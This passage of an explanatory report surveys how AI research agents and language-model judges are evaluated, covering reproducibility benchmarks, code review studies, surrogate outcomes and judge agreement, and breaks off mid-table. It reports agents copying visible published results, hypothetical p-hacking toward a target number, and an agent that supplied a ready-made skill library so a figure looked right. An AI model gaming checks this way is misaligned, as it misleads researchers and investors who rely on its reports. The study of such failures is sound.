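Two studies of social science separate the first two kinds of repetition. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents the original code and data for 54 papers and set 221 tasks, such as reporting a particular coefficient. The researchers had already run the code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the publication each time, except for ten tasks where essential data was missing. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks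 correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code referred to folders on the original author's computer.

Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that human researchers had fully reproduced. For each paper, a language model wrote out the method without the results and made empty copies of the results tables. Agents received these and the data, but not the original code, and had to write programs that filled in the tables. Another program then compared each cell with the original.

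The study covered seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The main results were regression coefficients, which measure the size and direction of an effect. Depending on the combination, 78% to 91% of the coefficients that agents produced had the same sign as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. For the best combination, more than 80% also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. But that combination produced only 81% of the coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 74% of the full set.

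A language model traced the largest share of the errors to papers that described their own code incompletely or wrongly. In one dataset, the number 200 stood for Democrats, but the paper omitted this, and one agent assumed the number was 100. A human working from the same description could make the same mistake. A mismatch can therefore be a reason to correct the paper's description rather than its finding.

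A mismatch with a published number can also come from variation between an agent's runs. When Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents replicate 20 papers a second time, the overall grade for a table usually changed little, but about half of the coefficients differed significantly from the same agent's earlier figures. An evaluator should run an agent several times before concluding that a published number is wrong.

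### Searching for the published number

Both Kohler and colleagues and Ye and colleagues hid the published results so that agents could not copy them. In early versions of the social science study, agents that could see the results often copied them. When Ye and colleagues left the key values visible in the astrophysics papers, some agents copied them, often after several failed attempts at the calculation, and scored 15 to 20 points higher.

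An agent that copies the published result is fairly easy to detect, because none of its code produces the number. It is harder to detect an agent that tries different analyses until one gives the published result. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the original code gives an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, but the paper reports 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03. An agent told to confirm the paper could control for different variables, drop some participants or calculate the standard errors another way until its results matched the published ones. It could defend each choice, and its final program would compute the published numbers.

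Even a modest search gives an agent many chances. Six yes-or-no choices allow 2⁶ = 64 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing close to the published figure, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

Analyses of the same data tend to give similar answers, so the real chance would be lower, but an agent can try far more than 64. A match found this way is poor evidence for the original finding. If an agent can't see the target, it can't tell which of the 64 analyses to prefer.

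Alizadeh and colleagues tested this tendency on the ten tasks with missing data, where the correct response was to report that the result couldn't be reproduced. The figures in the table are averages of three runs.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and the available data | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, plus the paper and an instruction to favour analyses close to it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

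Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the instruction. That is plausible for Codex, which did much better with the paper alone. Claude Code did no worse with the instruction than without it, so seeing the paper was enough to explain its errors. Neither comparison is precise, because there were only ten tasks.

Access to the paper slightly raised both agents' scores on the full set of 221 tasks, because it helped them with the ordinary ones. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have concluded that the access was harmless.

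### Why a test needs failed claims

If every claim in a test is true, a system that always answers "this replicates" gets a perfect score. An investor, though, needs a checker mainly for the claims that are false. Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, therefore included claims that had failed when people tested them. Their benchmark has 19 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human teams had already tested each one on new data as part of SCORE, a large project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and had fixed their criteria for success in advance. Fourteen claims met the criteria and five did not. (The paper also gives a different split in one place, but its reported scores fit only this one.)

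Agents had to plan an analysis, run it on the new data and decide whether the claim held. A language model graded the intermediate steps against the human teams' documents, and the researchers compared the final verdicts directly. GPT-5 did best, with 15 of 19 verdicts correct (79%). Approving every claim without reading it would have produced 14 correct verdicts (74%), more than GPT-4o (68%) or o3 (58%).

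Accuracy therefore makes GPT-5 look barely better than no checking at all. Its other scores imply that it confirmed 10 of the 14 claims that had replicated and rejected all five that had not. Averaging the success rates for the two groups gives

(10/14 + 5/5) / 2 ≈ 86%

while approving everything gives (14/14 + 0/5) / 2 = 50%. GPT-5 was a cautious checker, which may suit an investor who loses more from a false claim than from a missed opportunity. Five failed claims are too few to establish this, though. A checker that catches 80% of false claims would catch all of a random five about a third of the time.

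The agents were much worse at the first step of a real replication, which is finding new data. For 12 of the 19 claims, GPT-5 searched the web and found at least one of the sources the human team had used, but it found all of them for only three claims. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the data for the later steps, so the 15 correct verdicts don't show that GPT-5 could carry out a whole replication. The researchers also left out claims that would need a new experiment. The models they tested are all from 2025 or earlier, but according to the Center for Open Science, ReplicatorBench is now part of a Princeton leaderboard that will let developers test newer ones.

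### Replicating a figure on a small budget

Many experiments are too expensive to repeat in full. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the Replica tasks, which are designed around this problem. The 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, an agent reads a paper with one results figure blanked out and has one hour, with a seventh of an AI chip, to produce its own version of the figure. If the original experiment can't be run within those limits, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

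GPT-5.5 examines the agent's code, its record of the work and the original figure, then scores the attempt against a rubric written by Claude Opus 4.7. The rubric covers how closely the figures match, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, and whether the agent cheated. A program can't score the result by comparing values, because a smaller experiment will rarely give the same numbers as the original.

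An agent can draw a convincing figure without testing the claim it is meant to support. One paper showed that an AI agent playing a computer game could learn skills by exploring and then use them on new tasks. When Claude tried to replicate this, its best attempt gave the agent a ready-made library of skills, including some that solved the new tasks. The figure was supposed to show the benefit of learned skills, but the agent had not learned any of them.

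Falck and colleagues also used these scores to train Faraday, a small model that directs GPT-5.5 as it writes code. The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of 68 tasks from fields outside its training. Because Faraday was trained on the same judge's scores, human opinions are an important check. Experts preferred Faraday's work to that of the other two models in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen cases where the judge strongly favoured Faraday. They acknowledge that this can't show whether people would prefer its work on average.

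### Checking what AI systems discover

When an AI system reports a new finding, there is no published answer to compare it with. Automated review is not a reliable substitute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed automated review.

Edison Scientific, which builds AI systems for research, published an expert audit of its Kosmos system in November 2025. Kosmos reads papers and analyses data for hours, then writes a report that links each statement to code or to a paper. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. These interpretations often matter most to a reader,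 since they include conclusions such as why a drug works better in older patients.

At an accuracy of 79.4%, all ten statements behind a ten-statement argument would be right only about 10% of the time, assuming errors are independent. The audit checked whether statements fitted the existing data and literature, so a statement based on a chance pattern in that data could still pass.

New experiments can test whether a claimed result holds. In 2025 FutureHouse, the nonprofit from which Edison Scientific grew, reported that its Robin system had suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In laboratory tests, the drug helped retinal cells take up debris, as Robin had proposed. This supports the suggested mechanism, but the evidence came from the system's own developers and doesn't show that the drug would help patients. Other tests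 have been less favourable. In one, ratings of AI-written research ideas fell after researchers carried out the ideas.

Results are easier to check when the whole experiment runs on a computer. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models, so others could check the results by running the code. About a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publishing a study, making 32 corrections in total. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code. They also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that contained them. The record makes invented numbers easy to find, but it can't show whether a result would hold for a different model or dataset.

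### Human replication rates and what a failure means

Human research also often fails to replicate. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were on average half as large. In 2026 the SCORE project published replications from across the social and behavioural sciences, in which claims from about half of the papers replicated. The 79.4% for Kosmos isn't comparable with these rates and doesn't show that AI research is more reliable, because the Kosmos audit didn't test its statements on new data.

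A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. Researchers often plan a replication to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported, so one in five will miss a real effect of that size. The 2015 results suggest that true effects are often only half as large as reported. The chance of detecting an effect that small falls to about 29%, so most replications will fail even though the effect exists.

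Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the heart drug works better in older patients, and then a replication finds no significant difference. If there is no real difference, a replication will still find a significant one in the claimed direction about 2.5% of the time. The table shows how far the investor's estimate should fall.

| If the effect is real, its size is | Chance that a replication misses it | Probability that it is real after one failure | After two failures |
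|---|---|---|---|
| As large as reported | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Half as large as reported | 71% | 42% | 35% |

In the second case, even two failures leave the question open, and a larger trial would be more useful than a third one of the same size. The investor should also look at the measured difference and its margin of error. A result of 0.2 fewer heart attacks per 100 patients, give or take 0.5, would rule out the originally claimed reduction of three per 100 for the patients in the new trial, while 0.2 give or take 4 would not.

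Even a precise replication result can differ from the original because the patients differ. If patients in the new trial were already taking a medicine that protects older people's hearts, the drug might have had little left to prevent. Researchers can test this explanation by enrolling patients who don't take the medicine, preferably after writing down what result would count against the explanation.

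## Early scores compared with later results

Researchers can check how far to trust a quick score by scoring the same work again with a slower method that is closer to what people want. They have done this for software, research ideas and medical care. The quick method usually gave more favorable scores, but the size of the gap and its likely causes varied.

### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a *Research Update* comparing automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the original developer's tests. METR excluded several runs because the agent had found the developer's solution online.

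The agent's code passed all the developer's tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. None qualified, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the developer's tests had missed.

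The reviewers estimated that those four attempts needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a typical task had taken a developer. The code was therefore useful, though less finished than its test results suggested. Four attempts is also a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing code were ready to use, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four would be ready. The reviewers also worked for METR, not for the projects, and knew that an AI had written the code.

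The organisation ran a larger study in March 2026 that removed some of these doubts. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, and accepted 68% of them. To account for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers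 reject good AI code about as often as good human code, which nobody has checked.

The tests rarely rejected acceptable code. Maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable code for only one task. A failed test was much stronger evidence of bad code than a pass was of good code.

Test scores also seemed to rise faster than acceptance, by about 10 points a year, though this could be chance. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when the researchers included only models that led the field when they were released. In both studies the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Some of the rejected code might have been accepted after one round of comments.

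### Tasks with no automatic test

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on skills that matter for AI research, including with tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

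Models are improving on this kind of work too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. If a design can clear the bar without being useful, the bar is probably lower than what a working researcher needs. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

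This evidence is weaker than the maintainers' reviews in one respect. The maintainers judged the same code that the tests had scored, but here both the tasks and the scoring differ. Designing a good test of AI ability may be harder than most programming.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents did worse on work that its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour assignments, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

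Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which assignments went well. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents did best at monitoring model training, where they succeeded 79% of the time. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for users, although programs can test much of that code for speed and correct output.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

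*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' early ratings of research ideas hold up once someone carries the ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for language model research from human researchers and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts gave the AI's ideas higher scores, especially for novelty.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose topics they knew, then were randomly assigned an idea from those topics without being told whether a human or the AI wrote it. Humans wrote 19 of the ideas and the AI wrote 24. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets but not the central method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

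| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.025 for novelty and 0.004 or less for the others). The human ideas act as a control because they went through the same two rounds of review. Three of their four scores hardly changed, so stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain most of the drop in the AI ideas' scores.

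The table also shows human ideas ahead at the end, but that result is much less certain. When each project is counted once, none of the final differences between human and AI ideas is statistically significant. Some become significant when every review is counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence, so it is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their early lead.

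Early scores also predicted the later scores of individual ideas poorly. The correlations were mostly weak, and the one for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative. A laboratory that used the early scores to choose which AI ideas to fund would have gained little from them.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, almost all of them considered the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing. Six of the AI ideas called for evaluation by human experts or native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had praised such a plan, and another later criticised the lack of human evaluation. But removing these six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

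The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, chosen because one person could test them within three months, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old. Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, although reviewers rated the code quality equally. The later score is still an opinion, which reviewers gave after seeing experimental results but without waiting to see whether other scientists would find the work useful.

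### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the outcome that people want. They studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then ignore. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic.

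A panel of 108 physicians then read the records of 5,666 visits, without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's own models also reviewed the records, which makes three kinds of evaluation of the same tool.

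| Who judged | What they judged | Reduction with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Treatment errors in records | 21.5% | 19.4% to 23.7% |
| Physicians | Treatment errors in records | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |
| Patients | Not feeling better after eight days | 12% | about −3% to 24% |

The interval for patients is a rough calculation that counts every answered call. It would be wider if it accounted for each clinician having seen many patients.

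The patients' 12% is almost the same as the physicians' 12.7%, but the study was too small to tell a benefit of that size from no benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, the study would have needed about 24,000 answered calls in each group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000.

Two other weaknesses in the patients' answers could hide a benefit or create a false one. More than 60% of patients didn't answer the call, and those who were still ill may have been more or less likely to answer than those who had recovered. Korom and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory for that reason. Asking patients whether they feel better is also a poor way to detect differences in care. About 96% felt better within eight days whether or not the clinician had the tool, and missing high blood pressure will rarely make a patient feel worse by the following week.

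The physicians' ratings have a different weakness, because better notes can look like better care. The physicians read records and never met the patients, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. If a clinician asks about a child's fever but forgets to write down the answer, a prompt from the tool can complete the note and improve the rating without changing the child's care. History-taking, where this is most likely, had the largest fall in errors, at 32%. Better notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

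GPT-4.1's larger figure has two possible explanations, and the study can't distinguish between them. One is that GPT-4.1 graded more consistently than the physicians, who agreed only modestly on which visits contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22). Random grading mistakes make two groups look more alike than they are, so a more consistent grader would find a larger and more accurate difference. The other is that GPT-4.1 rewarded clinicians for following the tool, since the tool's model comes from the same company and may apply similar standards for what a good record contains.

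OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The results also depend on more than the software. In the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When an early measure can replace a late one

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because drug trials often measure blood pressure or another early sign instead of heart attacks and deaths. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate.

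A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the final outcome worse. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, partly because a damaged heart causes both the irregular beats and the deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of these patients drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose heartbeats had already improved on them. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Suppressing the irregular beats doesn't repair the heart, and these drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms.

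In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy. Among patients with the same early result, the treatment they received must make no difference to their chances of a good outcome:

P(outcome | early result, treatment) = P(outcome | early result)

The early result must also predict the outcome. If both conditions hold, and the early result is simply good or bad, then

effect on outcome = (outcome rate after a good early result − outcome rate after a bad one) × effect on the share of good early results

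A treatment then can't change the outcome without changing the early result, and a treatment that improves the early result also improves the outcome. The first condition is very demanding, because the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the early measure. In the heartbeat trial, some of the effect bypassed that measure.

An early score that correlates with later results can stop predicting them once people try to improve the score. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose last treatment signal was red, 54% of those where it was yellow and 34% of those where it was green. Penda's managers sensibly used the share of visits left in red to decide whom to coach. But if clinicians learned which words turned the signal green and typed them, the share of red visits would fall without any benefit to patients.

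In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a less demanding method that combines many early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. Researchers first take older data that include both the early measures and the outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then run a new experiment, apply the formula to its early measures, and compare the average prediction with and without the treatment. When the economists applied this method to a job training programme in California, a year and a half of employment records was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

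The treatment in the new experiment must be random, or as good as random. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition, which is more plausible for a dozen measures than for one. The relationship between the early measures and the outcome must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. This last assumption is especially questionable for AI systems, because a new model may produce work unlike anything in the old data.

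### An invented case with longer answers

Suppose a health service tests two versions of a chatbot, one with short answers and one with long answers, on 1,000 randomly chosen users each. Doctors rate every answer good or poor, and a month later the service checks whether each user got the right care. Half of each version's answers are medically correct. Users get the right care 80% of the time after a correct answer and 40% of the time after a wrong one, whatever its length. So 500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.4 = 600 users of each version get the right care.

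The doctors, however, find long answers more impressive. They rate 80% of correct short answers and 20% of wrong ones as good. They rate 90% of correct long answers and 50% of wrong ones as good, because the extra detail makes mistakes harder to spot.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that doctors rate good | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Wrong answers that doctors rate good | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
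| All answers that doctors rate good | 50% | 70% |
| Right care after an answer rated good | 72% | 66% |
| Right care after an answer rated poor | 48% | 47% |
| Right care overall | 60% | 60% |

For short answers, ratings predict outcomes well, since 72% of users got the right care after an answer rated good and only 48% after one rated poor. An evaluator who had only these outcomes and used Prentice's formula would expect a 20-point rise in the share of answers rated good to increase right care by 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8 percentage points, but the actual gain is zero. The condition fails because answers with the same rating are followed by different outcomes in the two versions, as the row for answers rated good shows.

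A second early measure could correct the prediction. Suppose another doctor checks the central medical claim in each answer against a guideline and makes no mistakes. In this example the outcome depends only on whether that claim is right, so a surrogate index would predict 80% for each correct answer and 40% for each wrong one, and would give the doctors' ratings no weight. It would correctly predict 60% for both versions.

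Suppose that some users stop reading before they reach the instruction to see a doctor this week, so a correct long answer leads to the right care only 70% of the time. The doctors read every answer to the end, so their ratings stay at 70% good. But only 500 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.4 = 550 users get the right care. Longer answers have raised the ratings by 20 points and lowered the outcome by 5. The check against the guideline also misses the harm, because the claims are still correct. A short quiz on what users think they should do next might detect it.

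The service can't know in advance which measures it needs, but it can record outcomes for each change to the chatbot and check whether the changes that raised ratings most also improved care most. This takes many changes and many users. The service would need about 1,600 users per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out the predicted gain of 4.8 points from even a single change. If ratings have predicted care well in the past, that record applies only to similar changes. For example, ten updates to the chatbot's medical knowledge would be a poor guide to another that only made its answers longer.

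## How closely language-model judges match experts

Penda Health's study needed 108 physicians to read patient records. Few organisations can arrange that, so many use a language model as the judge. Researchers test such a judge by comparing its grades with those of a group of people on the same fixed set of work, before anyone trains a model to earn high grades from it. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, fairly close to the rate at which two experts agreed with each other. HealthBench's grader agreed with experts well above chance. In other fields, results range from good agreement to almost none.

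### General chat in 2023

Much of the early confidence in model judges came from a test on everyday chat. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions with follow-ups and asked GPT-4 to choose between chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other.

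These questions, known as MT-Bench, were mostly ones an ordinary reader could judge, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 did much worse when it had to work out whether an answer was right. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one case it accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3 in 20, but a judge of the heart drug report would have no such solution.

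### School essays and biology

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five models' scores with experts' scores on four kinds of work. It measured error as the average gap between the two scores, as a percentage of the scale. On the essays, which experts scored from 1 to 6, an error of 13.4% is about two-thirds of a point. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 with one plain rubric, the approach that worked best overall.

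| Work | Who set the reference score | GPT-4.1's error | Non-experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Two or three expert graders per essay | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| 48 answers about biology techniques | Three doctoral-level biologists | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | Three people per reply | 9.8% | not tested |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | One of three doctoral-level biologists | 3.8% | not tested |

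Each test compared GPT-4.1 with only three non-experts: administrative assistants for a sample of the essays, and research assistants with at most introductory biology for the biology answers. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1 led by 3 percentage points on essays and 1.5 on biology, though the biology lead could easily be chance. This is reasonable evidence that the judge can replace an untrained grader. It doesn't show whether the judge does as well as another biologist, because Dev and colleagues didn't measure how much one biologist's scores typically differ from the others'.

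A small average error can also be misleading. On the DNA task, four of the five judges had the same error, 18.8%, when they used automatically tuned instructions. The most likely explanation is that they gave every attempt the same score. If so, a judge with no skill would have an error of about 19% on this task, and an error of 3.8% is less impressive than it looks next to a maximum of 100%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

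### Law and executive decisions

In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the judge, three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of the marks on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589.

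That is good for a fairly small model, but the task suited it because Chen and colleagues told the experts to limit each criterion to one requirement that could be checked from the answer alone. As with ProfBench, agreement on such narrow points doesn't necessarily mean agreement on the quality of the whole answer.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests overall judgement more directly. The study recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 tasks based on real cases. Two of them independently graded each response from six models, without knowing which model wrote it. They scored five general qualities, marked a checklist and ranked the six responses. A single language-model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then did the same.

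Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means the graders agree on the order of about 67% of pairs.

| Source of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Scores for general qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 |
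| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The judge agreed with an expert more often than two experts agreed with each other. This can happen when experts make many independent mistakes. If each expert ranks the better of two responses first 79% of the time, two experts will agree on 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with an expert on 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.10 = 73%. Both figures are close to the agreement rates for EuroExec's direct rankings.

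Arnal and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion. They attribute the high correlation to the judge exaggerating the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.82 points in the judge's scores and 1.10 in the experts'. Exaggeration alone can't raise Kendall's tau, though, since tau depends only on order. But the judge may have given more weight than the experts did to something that separates the models consistently, such as thoroughness or polish. Its rankings would then be consistent but not necessarily correct.

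The exaggeration still matters to anyone who needs to know whether a response is good enough. The experts found that GPT-5.5 met 58.4% of the checklist on average, while the judge put it at 51.1%. Both ranked the six models in the same order, so a company choosing a model would reach the same decision with either set of scores. But a company that accepts only responses above a fixed mark might accept different responses depending on which scores it used.

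Language-model judges do worst where experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to predict which proposals safety researchers would prefer, and only one did better than guessing.

### Ranking systems and grading single answers

Language-model judges can agree closely on how whole systems rank but much less on the quality of individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models by average score had a correlation of 0.99. For individual answers by the same model, the correlation between two judges' scores was only 0.72. No person graded the answers, so these figures show how far the judges agreed with each other, not whether they were right.

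The gap exists because averaging shrinks independent errors. Suppose system A's answers are always 0.5 points better than system B's, and a judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.41 points, so the judge will put A ahead on a single task only 64% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the error in the average difference falls to 0.14 points, and the judge will almost never get the order wrong.

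When a judge has a consistent bias, averaging more of its scores can make it more likely to prefer the worse answer. If A is 0.5 points better than B, but the judge gives B an extra 0.8 points for its confident style, B appears to be 0.3 points better.

| | Judge puts A ahead on one task | Judge puts A ahead over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Random errors and a 0.8-point bias towards B | 42% | 2% |

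A larger test makes the judge more consistent in both rows, but in the second row it becomes consistently wrong. We would expect a correlation of 0.99 between judges whether they had no bias or all shared the same bias.

Rankings are also easier when the systems differ a lot. The 32 models in the study by Song and colleagues ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 points out of 10, because they included models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Absolute agreement, which also falls when one judge is more generous than another, averaged 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was only 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model.

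Chen and colleagues' legal test shows a similar pattern between a language-model judge and lawyers. The judge and a lawyer disagreed on about a fifth of individual marks but put 90% of pairs of models in the same order. Across all 18 models in the benchmark, other judges agreed with the main one on the order of at least 151 of 153 pairs (99%). Those 18 had a much wider range of scores than the six that the lawyers graded, so the difference between 90% and 99% exaggerates how much better judges agree with each other than with lawyers.

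Accurate average scores are enough for a leaderboard, but an investor with one report on the heart drug needs the score for that report to be right. A developer who uses individual scores in training needs each of them to be right too.

### When judges share a mistake

Song and colleagues describe an investment pitch for a company in China that planned to sell after-school tutoring. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of this kind. The judges agreed less when the researchers made them write down relevant knowledge before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

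Judges also agree partly because they use the same rubric. For answers by two strong models, the correlation between judges was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric and about 0.62 when they all used the same five headings but wrote their own criteria. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that much reported agreement is superficial. The difference is weak evidence for that claim, since graders who look at different qualities should give different scores, but it is a good reason not to treat high agreement under one rubric as independent confirmation.

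Researchers need people's scores as well as the judges' to find out whether judges share mistakes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people independently rated each answer, and then five models did. The table shows the average correlation between two graders of each kind.

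| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
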